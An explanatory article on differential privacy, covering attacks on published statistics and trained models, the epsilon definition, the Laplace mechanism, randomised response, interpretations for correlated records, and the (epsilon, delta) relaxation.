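# Differential privacy: the definition, how privacy losses compose, and why tight bounds matter

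## How published results reveal the data behind them

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of an algorithm that takes in data about people and releases a result, such as a count, a table or a trained model. The algorithm must be random, for instance because it adds noise to its answers. It is differentially private if adding, removing or changing any one person's data would barely alter the probability of any output. A number called epsilon limits how much the probability can change, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau adopted it for results of the 2020 census, and engineers use it when they train models on sensitive records.

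Researchers call such an algorithm a mechanism. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, defines a mechanism as any randomised algorithm that maps a dataset to an output, so each dataset produces a probability distribution over outputs. An attacker is anyone who tries to learn about an individual from the output. The attacks below use only what the data holder chose to publish and what the attacker already knew, and none involves breaking into a computer.

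### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose a local authority publishes two tables about the children in one small district. One covers ages 0 to 4, for planning nurseries, and the other covers ages 0 to 5, for planning school places.

| Age band | Children in the district | Referred to social services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 61 | 7 |
| 0 to 5 | 62 | 8 |
| Difference (age 5) | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting one published row from the other leaves a table about a single five-year-old, whose neighbours can now learn of the referral, though each row looks harmless on its own. The UK's Government Analysis Function, which issues guidance to official statisticians, calls this problem differencing and uses the same pair of age bands to warn about it. Large counts don't prevent it, since 10,418 minus 10,417 is also one.

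### Reconstruction from noisy counts

An obvious fix is to add a small error to every count. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) works out how much error is too little to protect privacy. In its model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people: 1 if the person has some sensitive trait, 0 if not. A query asks how many people in a chosen subset have a 1, and the attacker sees an answer that is wrong by at most E.

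*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an attacker's queries can treat everyone alike and pick people out only by attributes the attacker already knows, such as age or street, without naming anyone.

Suppose for now that a data holder has one secret bit for each of 100 people and publishes the number of 1s in every possible subset, with an error of at most 5. The attacker writes down any list of 100 bits whose counts are all within 5 of the published answers. Such a list exists because the true one qualifies. Now consider the people for whom the attacker's list has a 0 and the truth is 1. The attacker does not know who they are, but they form a subset, so one of the published answers is about exactly them. The true count for that subset is its full size, and the count from the attacker's list is zero. Both are within 5 of the same published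 answer, so they differ by at most 10, and the subset has at most 10 members. By the same argument, at most 10 people have a 1 on the list when the truth is 0. The list is therefore wrong about at most 20 of the 100 people. In general, if the error is at most E, the list is wrong about at most 4E people, so answers that are off by up to 5% of the population reveal at least 80% of the secret bits.

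Answering 2^100 questions is impractical, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that asking about a number of random subsets proportional to n is enough, provided that the error is well below the square root of n. The attacker's computation is also quick. The attacker lets each entry be a fraction between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of inequalities) to find a list that fits the answers, and rounds each entry to 0 or 1, which avoids searching through lists of bits.

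Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin later gave a version of the attack with explicit constants, which Dwork and colleagues set out in full. For a database of n people, the attacker uses 2n well-chosen counts. If each count is off by at most E, the attacker gets at most 16E² people wrong. With 10,000 people and 20,000 counts, each off by at most 7, the attacker gets at most 784 people wrong, so more than 92% right.

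Every accurate answer rules out the lists of secrets that contradict it. With enough answers, the only lists that remain are close to the truth, however the data holder produced the errors. Dwork and Aaron Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery in their textbook on differential privacy.

Larger errors block this attack but don't necessarily protect anyone. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who discards a random half of the records and publishes scaled-up statistics about the rest. The errors are around the square root of n or a little more, and no attacker can reconstruct the discarded half. But the output may completely expose everybody in the remaining half.

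*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, in which case an attacker cannot tell which is the real one. This is true of many actual releases, which contain far fewer counts than the theorem assumes, but some individuals are still exposed. In *Research highlights*, the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted describes an attack by Terrance Liu and colleagues that does not need a unique solution. The attacker draws up claims, such as "exactly one person in this block is 70", and uses integer programming to check whether each claim holds in every database that fits the statistics. Any claim that does must be true. Having many possible databases may therefore limit how many people a modest release exposes, but it does not protect a person whose record is the same in all of them.

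### A trained model as a published result

A training algorithm is a mechanism. It takes a dataset, makes random choices (the starting values, the order of the examples) and returns the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone who can download the weights or query the model sees a result computed from the data.

A published language model can contain some of its training data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loosely, it has memorised a passage if training made it assign that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower, and happens when someone prompts the model and it outputs the passage.

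Telling memorisation from good guessing requires a comparison with text the model never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data end. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real one. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages (37 of them). The false-alarm rate on the unseen passages was 0.04%, and even that came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data. For 10-token continuations, the rates were 7.54% for training passages and 1.84% for unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be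 ordinary predictability.

Models memorise some texts much more than others. To test Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the same researchers compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a novel by the same author published after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later novel's own prose. By that test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be very likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The model had memorised practically none of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the test.

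*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and lists repetition in the training data among the causes. A best-selling novel probably appears in the training data many times, in quotations and copies, while a single patient's letter would not. The measurements therefore show that training data can be recovered from a model, but they do not give the risk for a record that appeared only once.

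### Membership inference and its two errors

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a certain person's record was in the data. Dwork and colleagues call this tracing. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data come from a drug trial or an abortion clinic's patient list.

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that simple averages can reveal whether a person took part in a genetic study. The attacker needs the person's DNA and the study's published averages, which record how common each genetic variant was among the participants. The attacker then checks whether the person's variants are closer overall to the study's averages than to those of the general population. Each variant gives almost no evidence, but thousands together can settle the question. In response to this work, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research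 funder, changed their rules on access to such averages. Adding noise to the averages makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. To identify at least one participant, the attacker needs averages for about as many attributes as the study has participants if the averages are exact, and about the square of that number if they are very rough.

Judging a membership inference attack requires two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of outsiders that the attacker wrongly calls members, and the false negative rate is the share of members that the attacker misses. If an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in the data, and flags 80 of the members and 90 of the outsiders, the false negative rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 10%. Even so, more than half of the people flagged (90 of 170) were never in the data. For this reason, researchers often ask how many members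 an attack finds when its false positive rate is held very low, for example at 0.1%.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks for inferring whether a text was in a model's training data. They tested it on language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attacker uses reference models, some trained with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles in how well it predicts that text. The team trained more than 4,000 reference models. Under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data, the attack gave a random training text a higher score than a random text the model wasn't trained on less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ten passes raised the figure to about 80% for one model.

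Among the 1,000 texts that scored highest in an attack on one of these models, 713 were in its training data. Random picks would have found about 500, since half of the pool was training data. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to produce any of the 713 with meaningful probability; even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can thus reveal that a text was in its training data even when extracting the text itself is impractical. These models are small by current standards, and the attack was weak on average. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports better results for attacks on data used to fine-tune a model or placed in its prompt, which is where a hospital or a bank would be likelier to put its own records.

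### Removing names, grouping and rounding

The oldest way to protect people in a dataset is to strip out their names. This fails when someone else holds a list, such as a voter register, that has names and a few of the same attributes, because the shared attributes link the two. An attacker can also link several releases from the same dataset. The Government Analysis Function describes a dataset of 12 variables from which an office publishes four extracts, each of which may be safe alone. One has sex, ethnic group and education; another has occupation, education, religion and sexual orientation. Because the extracts share variables, an attacker can match records across them and, for someone with an unusual combination of attributes, connect the sensitive ones to the visible ones.

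Grouping means merging categories until no cell is small. In one of the guidance's examples, a table of women's benefit claims shows a single claimant aged 16 to 24, so anyone who knows her can see that she receives sickness benefit. Merging all ages up to 59 hides her, but it loses most of the detail and still leaves counts of 1 and 2 among the over-59s. Grouping also doesn't prevent subtraction, since subtracting the count for ages 0 to 4 from the count for ages 0 to 5 gives the count for age 5.

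The guidance credits rounding with protecting against differencing, but whether it does depends on where the counts fall. If the referrals in the district table are rounded to the nearest multiple of 3, the 7 becomes 6 and the 8 becomes 9. A neighbour who knows that the district has only one five-year-old can reason that the two rounded figures would be the same if the child had not been referred. They differ, so the child was referred. If the counts had been 6 and 7, both would have rounded to 6 and the neighbour would have learned nothing. Over many tables the protection fails altogether. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 3 causes an error of at most 1, and by Dwork and Yekhanin's bound, 20,000 suitable counts with that error reveal all but 16 of 10,000 secrets.

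Random noise prevents the neighbour's trick, but if the office draws fresh noise each time it publishes a number, anyone can average the noise away. Fixing the noise for each cell, as the 2021 census of England and Wales did, prevents this. An attacker may still be able to compute the same total from different cells, such as men plus women or young plus old, and average over their different errors. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) similarly combines averaging with subtraction to recover exact counts from an algorithm that adds small, bounded noise. The guidance soundly advises offices to keep a log of past releases and consider them together, but it doesn't explain how to calculate when those releases together reveal too much.

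### What a guarantee would have to do

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this standard, because of what an attacker may already know. For example, if a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes learns more about his health, even if he took no part in the study. Dwork and colleagues replaced this standard with the goal that anything someone can learn about you from a published result, they could also have learned if your data had been left out.

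That goal has to be met even against attackers nobody has encountered yet. Ted, in *Paper highlight*, describes how Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined defences for machine learning models that their inventors had tested with attacks and found safe. With stronger attacks, and a measure based on the worst-protected records instead of the average, the attacks succeeded 7 to 53 times as often. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) therefore requires protection against attackers who use any method of computation and have any outside knowledge, including that of people who know their targets intimately.

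The guarantee also has to let a data holder put a number on what each release reveals and calculate from those numbers a limit on what all the releases reveal together. People's data go into one release after another, often from offices that do not consult each other, and two releases were enough to reveal the five-year-old's referral.

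## The definition with epsilon alone

Pure differential privacy is the version of the definition that has epsilon (ε) as its only parameter. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, revised the paper in which they had introduced the definition eleven years earlier. They call a mechanism M ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

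Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Here M(x) is the random output of M on dataset x, and S can be any set of outputs, such as all published counts above 7. Since e is about 2.718, the probability that the output falls in S can grow by a factor of at most 1.11 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.72 when it is 1, and 2,981 when it is 8. The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped, so no probability can shrink by more than the same factor. At epsilon 0, all datasets of the same size would give the same distribution of outputs, so the output would be perfectly private but useless.

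All the randomness comes from the mechanism. The inequality contains no assumption about which datasets are likely or what an attacker knows, and it must hold for every pair of neighbours, including datasets that nobody will ever collect.

An exact count fails this test. In the district with one five-year-old, the exact number of referrals is 8 with probability 1 if that child was referred and with probability 0 if not. No finite epsilon can satisfy the definition here, because any multiple of zero is zero. For the same reason, a mechanism without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset.

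It would be simpler to limit the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, but this would let in some very bad mechanisms. The original 2006 text of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* gives the example of a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record in full. Changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, or one in a million for a million people. Yet the mechanism exposes somebody every time it runs. The ratio catches this, because publishing Alice's true record has probability 1/n if the record is in the data and zero if it isn't. (A common relaxation adds a small slack, delta, to the right-hand side of the inequality.)

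### Neighbouring datasets and the unit of privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, but researchers define this difference in two ways. In the 2017 text by Dwork and colleagues, one dataset contains everything in the other plus one more person's data. In the 2006 text, both datasets have the same number of records and differ in the value of one record.

Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another. A mechanism with an epsilon of 1 for adding or removing a person therefore has an epsilon of at most 2 for replacing one, which raises the limit on the ratio of output probabilities from about 2.7 to about 7.4. Comparing two systems by epsilon alone can therefore be off by a factor of two in the exponent if one epsilon is for adding or removing a person and the other is for replacing one.

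The two versions also protect different information. Under replacement, a clinic can publish its exact number of patients with epsilon equal to zero, because swapping one patient for another never changes the number. Publishing it does not satisfy the definition under adding and removing, because an attacker who knows every patient but one could use the number to tell whether the last person attends the clinic. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, keep replacement but include a blank among the possible records, so that replacing a record with the blank represents a person who stays out of the dataset.

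The data holder must also choose the unit of privacy. Suppose a hospital's dataset has one row per visit. If neighbouring datasets differ in one row, epsilon limits what the output reveals about a single visit. A patient with 20 visits has 20 rows, and at an epsilon of 0.5 per row the limit for all of them together is 10, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 22,000. If neighbouring datasets differ in all the rows of one patient, an epsilon of 0.5 covers the whole patient, but the hospital must add more noise. Some data have no obvious unit. A row in a list of friendships concerns two people, and in a collection of documents one person may have written many and appear in others.

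### Randomised response

In 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined, Stanley Warner proposed a differentially private method for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

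| True answer | Probability of saying yes | Probability of saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each answer the interviewer could hear is three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so e^ε = 3 and epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. The full output lists everyone's answers, but if neighbouring datasets differ only in one person's true answer, the probabilities of all the other answers are the same in both and cancel out of the ratio. For any other epsilon, people tell the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 52.5% at an epsilon of 0.1.

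The interviewer can still estimate how common the behaviour is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have done it. On average, 225 of them and 175 of the other 700 say yes, for a total of 400. If nobody had done it, about 250 would have said yes, and each person who has done it adds 0.5 to the expected number. The interviewer therefore subtracts 250 from 400 and doubles the result to get 300. The coin tosses give this estimate a standard deviation of about 27 people.

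### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

An organisation that holds the true records can instead compute the true statistic and add noise once. The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most the statistic can change between neighbouring datasets. For a statistic with several numbers, Δ is the largest possible sum of their absolute changes.

A count has a sensitivity of 1. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, because one person could earn any amount. If the office first caps each income at £100,000, adding or removing a person changes the sum by at most £100,000. A table that counts people by age band has a sensitivity of 1 when a person is added or removed, however many bands there are, because each person falls into one band. Under replacement its sensitivity is 2, because a new age can lower one count and raise another. Sensitivity is a property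 of the question, so it does not depend on the data the office holds.

The Laplace distribution with scale λ has density 1/(2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ). The density peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and a sample's average distance from zero is λ. The Laplace mechanism publishes f(x) + Y, where f is the statistic and Y is Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε.

The proof that this is ε-differentially private is short. On dataset x, the density of an output t is proportional to e^(−ε|t − f(x)|/Δ). Dividing this by the density of the same output on a neighbour x′ gives

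e^(ε(|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)/Δ).

The distances from t to f(x′) and to f(x) differ by at most the distance between f(x) and f(x′), which is at most Δ, so the exponent is at most ε. Since this bound holds at every output t, it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs.

Suppose a neighbour of the five-year-old already knows that exactly seven younger children were referred. The true count for ages 0 to 5 is then 8 if the five-year-old was referred and 7 if not. The office publishes this count with noise at an epsilon of 1. A published value of 8 or more is 2.72 times as likely if the child was referred, a value of 7 or less is 2.72 times as likely if the child was not, and 7.5 is equally likely either way. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between these two likelihoods. Here it is always between −1 and 1.

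The error of a noisy count does not depend on how many people are in the data.

| Epsilon | Average error | Error in half of all cases | Error in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | under 7 | under 30 |
| 1 | 1 | under 0.7 | under 3 |

An error of 30 on a count of 10,000 is 0.3%. If those 10,000 people were half of a random sample of 20,000, sampling alone would typically move the count by about 70. But with only eight referrals in the district, an epsilon of 0.1 would make the published number useless.

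### Trusting a curator, or nobody

In the trusted-curator model, one organisation holds the true data and adds noise to what it publishes, so people have to trust it to keep the records safe and add the noise honestly. In the local model, people randomise their own data before sharing it, as in randomised response, so they don't have to trust the collector. Dwork and colleagues mention browser statistics and Apple's collection of trending behaviour as early uses of the local model.

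Local protection greatly reduces accuracy. In the survey of 1,000 people, randomised response at an epsilon of ln 3 gave a standard deviation of about 27, whereas a curator using Laplace noise at the same epsilon would have a standard deviation of 1.3. With a million people, the figure for randomised response would rise to about 870, while the curator's would stay at 1.3. This is because every person's coin tosses add to the error in the local model, but the curator adds noise only once.

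One advantage of the local model is that once the interviewer has the randomised answers, anyone can use them to estimate the number of yeses among women, or among people over 60, without any further loss of privacy, whereas a curator must allow for each extra count. But this works only for questions that the randomised answers can support. Suppose each record has d yes-or-no attributes, and an analyst picks some of them and asks how many people have an odd number of yeses among those. This is a single count, so a curator can answer it with noise of scale 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues proved that if people randomise their records before the analyst picks, then for most choices the collected answers can't reliably distinguish a population where everybody has an odd number from one where nobody does, unless the number of people grows exponentially with d.

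### Later processing and larger groups

Anything computed from a differentially private output has at least the same guarantee. To see why, let g be a function applied to the output of M, let T be any set of results, and let S be the set of outputs that g maps into T. Then g(M(x)) is in T exactly when M(x) is in S, so the inequality for S is also the inequality for T. If g tosses coins, the argument works for each sequence of tosses, and therefore for the average over those sequences.

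An office can therefore round a noisy count or replace a negative one with zero without increasing the privacy loss. The same result limits attackers, because matching the output against a voter register, running an integer program on it, and applying a method not yet invented are all functions of the output. The guarantee stops covering the result only if someone goes back to the original records, since that new use of the data has its own privacy loss, which adds to the first.

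The guarantee extends to groups, but it weakens as they grow. A family of four can be removed from a dataset one person at a time. Each removal multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so removing all four multiplies it by at most e^(4ε). At an epsilon of 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 7.4 for the family and 1.6 for each member.

The guarantee has to weaken for larger groups if the published result is to be useful. With 1,000 people and an epsilon of 0.0001, replacing every record would change the probability of any output by at most 11%, so the result would be nearly the same whatever the data. A useful epsilon therefore can't be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

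### What epsilon means for an attacker's beliefs

Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except yours, and is deciding between two possible values for it. The attacker's odds are the probability of one value divided by the probability of the other, so a 50% belief means odds of 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies these odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two possible datasets. Differential privacy limits that ratio to e^ε, so the new odds are at most e^ε times the old ones, whatever the attacker believed at the start.

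| Belief before | Highest belief after, epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

Some mechanisms reach these ceilings. Every answer in randomised response does, so if people tell the truth with probability 3/4, a yes raises a 50% belief to exactly 75%. A single noisy count comes close. If the neighbour guesses that the five-year-old was referred whenever the published count is above 7.5, the guess is wrong 30% of the time at an epsilon of 1, but less than 1% of the time at an epsilon of 8. An epsilon of 8 therefore gives the child hardly any protection in a single count. Whether it is acceptable for another mechanism depends on how close attacks on that mechanism can come to the ceiling.

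Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, express the same limit through the two error rates of an attack. If an attack on a mechanism with pure differential privacy has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it can detect a member with a probability of at most e^ε times 0.1%, which is 0.27% at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 8, the definition allows the attack to detect up to 99.97% of members.

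A person deciding whether to take part in a study may care more about consequences than about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks an insurer would refuse her with a probability of 2% if the study were published without her record. The insurer's decision depends only on the published result and on things that her taking part doesn't change. So if she takes part, the probability of refusal is at most 2.2% at an epsilon of 0.1, and at most 5.4% at an epsilon of 1. Dwork and colleagues credit Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with this interpretation, which also implies that people have little to gain from lying about their data.

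### What a study may still reveal

Suppose the insurer from the smoking example believes that 5% of smokers get lung disease, and a study with an epsilon of 0.1 then shows that the figure is 15%. The insurer knows that Alice smokes, so it triples its estimate of her risk. Differential privacy still holds, even though the estimate rose by far more than a factor of 1.11, because the insurer learned about Alice from the other smokers and would have reached practically the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study.

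The limit on odds applied to an attacker who knew every record but one. The insurer doesn't know the other records, so each of them is evidence about how dangerous smoking is, and therefore about Alice. Health researchers wouldn't want to prevent such inferences, which are the point of the study.

### Records that depend on one another

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala turned this into a stronger objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). The insurer learned a fact about smokers in general, but if people's records are closely related, an attacker can learn a private fact about one particular person in the same way.

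Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. An office publishes the number of cases in the household with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.5. A published value of 10 or more is e^5, or 148, times as likely if the household is infected, so seeing one raises an attacker's belief that Bob is ill from 50% to 99.3%. The rule about odds, applied to Bob alone, would give at most 62%. The mechanism still satisfies the definition, which allows a factor of e^(10ε) for a group of ten.

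Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, had already worked out a Bayesian interpretation that holds in such cases. They compare the attacker's beliefs after the release with those the attacker would have formed from the same output if the office had replaced Bob's record with a fixed default value, rather than with the attacker's beliefs before the release.

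If the default is "not infected", the household's true count without Bob's record is 0 or 9. A published value of 10 or more is then e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely if the household is infected, and the attacker is 98.9% sure that Bob is ill. Bob's record adds less than half a percentage point to that confidence. Its effect is largest when the published value is close to 5, but is still only about 12 points.

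Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved that a limit of this sort holds for any prior beliefs, including those that link people's records. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the output under one candidate dataset by a weighted average of its probabilities under all the candidates. Leaving out Bob's record changes the numerator and denominator by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the attacker's probability for any dataset changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The probability of any conclusion therefore changes by at most e^(2ε) − 1, which is 22 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.1. Above an epsilon of about 0.35, this second limit exceeds 100 points and is uninformative, but the limit on the factor still holds.

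Other researchers took the objection to mean that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, or an attacker who knows all the records but one. Tschantz and colleagues point out that both camps agree on the mathematics. Under either assumption, differential privacy limits how much an attacker can infer about a person from the output. Without either assumption, limiting such inferences is a strictly stronger requirement than differential privacy. The camps disagree about whether this makes such an assumption part of the definition.

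Calling the attacker who knows everything else "strong" is also confusing, because that attacker sometimes learns less. Someone who already knows that the other nine people in Bob's household are infected learns nothing from the published count.

Tschantz and colleagues argue that the definition is about cause and effect and needs neither assumption. They distinguish a person's attribute, such as having a genetic disease, from the data point the person provides. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a hereditary disease. Learning that Ada's record is positive makes it more likely that Byron's is too, so the output is associated with both records, and its probability can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Changing only Ada's record, as a clerk might by mistake, does not change Byron's, so the factor is at most e^ε.

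Changing Ada's genes before Byron's birth would again affect two records, hers and his, while changing Byron's genes would affect only his own. Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of what Ada writes on the form to a factor of e^ε, but not the effect of her disease.

Tschantz and colleagues proved that differential privacy is equivalent, with the same epsilon, to a limit of e^ε on the effect of setting any one data point to any value, provided that the limit holds for every possible population and not just the real one. For example, suppose a mechanism takes two records with values 0, 1 or 2 and returns 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, except that it always returns 0 when both values are 2. This mechanism is not differentially private, because an output of 1 is impossible when both values are 2 and becomes possible when either record changes. But if nobody in the real population has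 the value 2, changing one record never triggers the exception, so a check of that population alone would find no effect on the output probabilities.

Both replies show that the guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, but only for a narrower promise. Bob learns that his own form adds little to what an attacker can find out, which helps him decide whether to fill it in. The guarantee does not help him keep his illness secret if the rest of the household takes part.

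In his case the office could fix this by making the household the unit of privacy. The sensitivity would then be 10, the noise scale would be 20 instead of 2, and the attacker's belief could not go above 62%. This works because the related records form a small group that the office can identify. Smokers' records are also related in this sense, but noise large enough to hide all smokers as a group would hide the link between smoking and lung disease.

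Other definitions are meant to directly limit what an attacker can infer, but they rely on assumptions. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) discusses two of them, Pufferfish (proposed by Kifer and Machanavajjhala) and coupled-worlds privacy. One version of coupled-worlds privacy compares an attacker's conclusions only for a restricted set of prior beliefs. A data holder who uses such a definition has to decide which beliefs to allow for, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with different ones.

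## Delta and the trade-off between epsilon and delta

Pure differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, even one that occurs once in a billion runs. Some useful mechanisms exceed this limit, but only on very rare outputs. Approximate differential privacy is a weaker definition that allows such mechanisms, and its second parameter, delta (δ), sets how far a probability may exceed the limit.

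Ted's *Almost differential privacy* shows the need for delta with a survey that asks people for their favourite colour and lets them write anything. An office wants to publish how many people gave each answer, with Laplace noise on every count. Suppose only one person would write "ultramarine". The table has an ultramarine row if she takes part and no such row if she doesn't, so noise on the counts can't hide whether she took part. The office can't add noisy rows for all the answers nobody gave, because people could have written anything.

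The office can instead drop every row whose noisy count is below a threshold, say 5. Suppose the noise has scale 1/ln 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1. The ultramarine row then survives only if the noise adds at least 4 to its true count of 1, which happens with probability 1/2 × e^(−4 ln 3) = 1/162, or 0.6%. When it does, the output could not have occurred without her, and the ratio in the pure definition is infinite. A threshold of 15 reduces this probability to about one in ten million, but the office loses most colours that fewer than 15 people named.

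A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The colour survey with a threshold of 5 satisfies this with ε = ln 3 and δ = 1/162. Setting δ to zero gives back the pure definition. Processing the output later still can't weaken the guarantee, because the argument for pure differential privacy also works with δ added to the right-hand side.

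Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006) introduced this definition in *Our Data, Ourselves*, partly to cover earlier results that used Gaussian noise. They pointed out that the inequality has to hold for sets of outputs, not just for each output separately. For example, a mechanism that publishes every record in full, followed by a random 20-digit number, would pass a check of each output separately, because any single output has a probability of at most 10^−20, which is below any delta in use. With pure differential privacy, checking each output is enough, as in the proof for Laplace noise.

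### Why delta is not the probability of failure

People often explain the definition as ε-differential privacy with probability 1 − δ, so that delta is the probability that the guarantee fails. Ted uses this explanation as a first approximation but notes in a footnote that it is technically incorrect. It works for the colour survey but can be misleading for other mechanisms.

The mechanism that publishes one of n records at random satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/n, because replacing one record changes no probability by more than 1/n, as Sarwate and colleagues also note. For a million people, delta is only 0.000001, yet the mechanism exposes one person's record every time it runs, because delta limits the risk to each person separately.

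Delta has to be far below 1/n, because the definition allows a mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability δ, which exposes n × δ people on average. With a million people, that is ten people per run at a delta of 10^−5 and one person per thousand runs at 10^−9. But researchers who train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, usually report a delta of 10^−5, only half of 1/n.

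Even with a tiny delta, a mechanism can reveal the entire database. Another of Ted's examples returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ, and it satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0. He argues that such a risk can be acceptable if it is small enough, since the lifetime probability of being hit by lightning is around one in 10,000, and the data holder's software may have bugs or someone may break in. This argument is reasonable for a delta of 10^−9 but less persuasive at 10^−5, where a data holder with many releases would take the risk again with each one.

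These mechanisms are designed to use all of delta as the probability of a catastrophic privacy failure. Most real mechanisms don't fail this way, and to describe how they behave we need to look at the privacy loss.

### Privacy loss as a random quantity

The privacy loss of an output y is

L = ln(Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y]),

with densities in place of probabilities if the output is a continuous number. Since the mechanism draws y at random from M(x), the loss L is random too. In the version of randomised response where people tell the truth with probability 3/4, someone whose true answer is yes produces a loss of ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains the sign: a positive loss is evidence for the true dataset, and a negative loss is evidence for the wrong one. The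 average can't be negative, because an output drawn from the true dataset can't on average point away from it. Here the average is 0.55.

A mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy if the loss never exceeds ε for any pair of neighbours. It is tempting to define the approximate version by requiring that the loss exceed ε with probability at most δ, but this is a different and stricter condition, which *Quantification of privacy loss* lists as probabilistic differential privacy. Any mechanism that meets it also satisfies approximate differential privacy with the same epsilon and delta. The converse is false, because the smallest delta that a mechanism satisfies at a given epsilon is

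δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))],

where E is the average over the random output, and one takes the pair of neighbours for which the result is largest.

The formula comes from the set S that requires the largest delta. Let p(y) and p′(y) be the probabilities of y under x and x′. For any S, delta must be at least the total of p(y) − e^ε p′(y) over the outputs in S. This total is largest when S contains exactly the outputs where the difference is positive, which are those with a loss L above ε. Since p′(y) = p(y) × e^(−L), each of these outputs contributes p(y) × (1 − e^(ε − L)), and adding the contributions gives the average in the formula.

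An output with a finite loss above epsilon therefore adds only part of its probability to delta. It adds 10% if its loss is 0.1 above epsilon, and 63% if its loss is 1 above. An output with an infinite loss, such as the ultramarine row, adds all of its probability.

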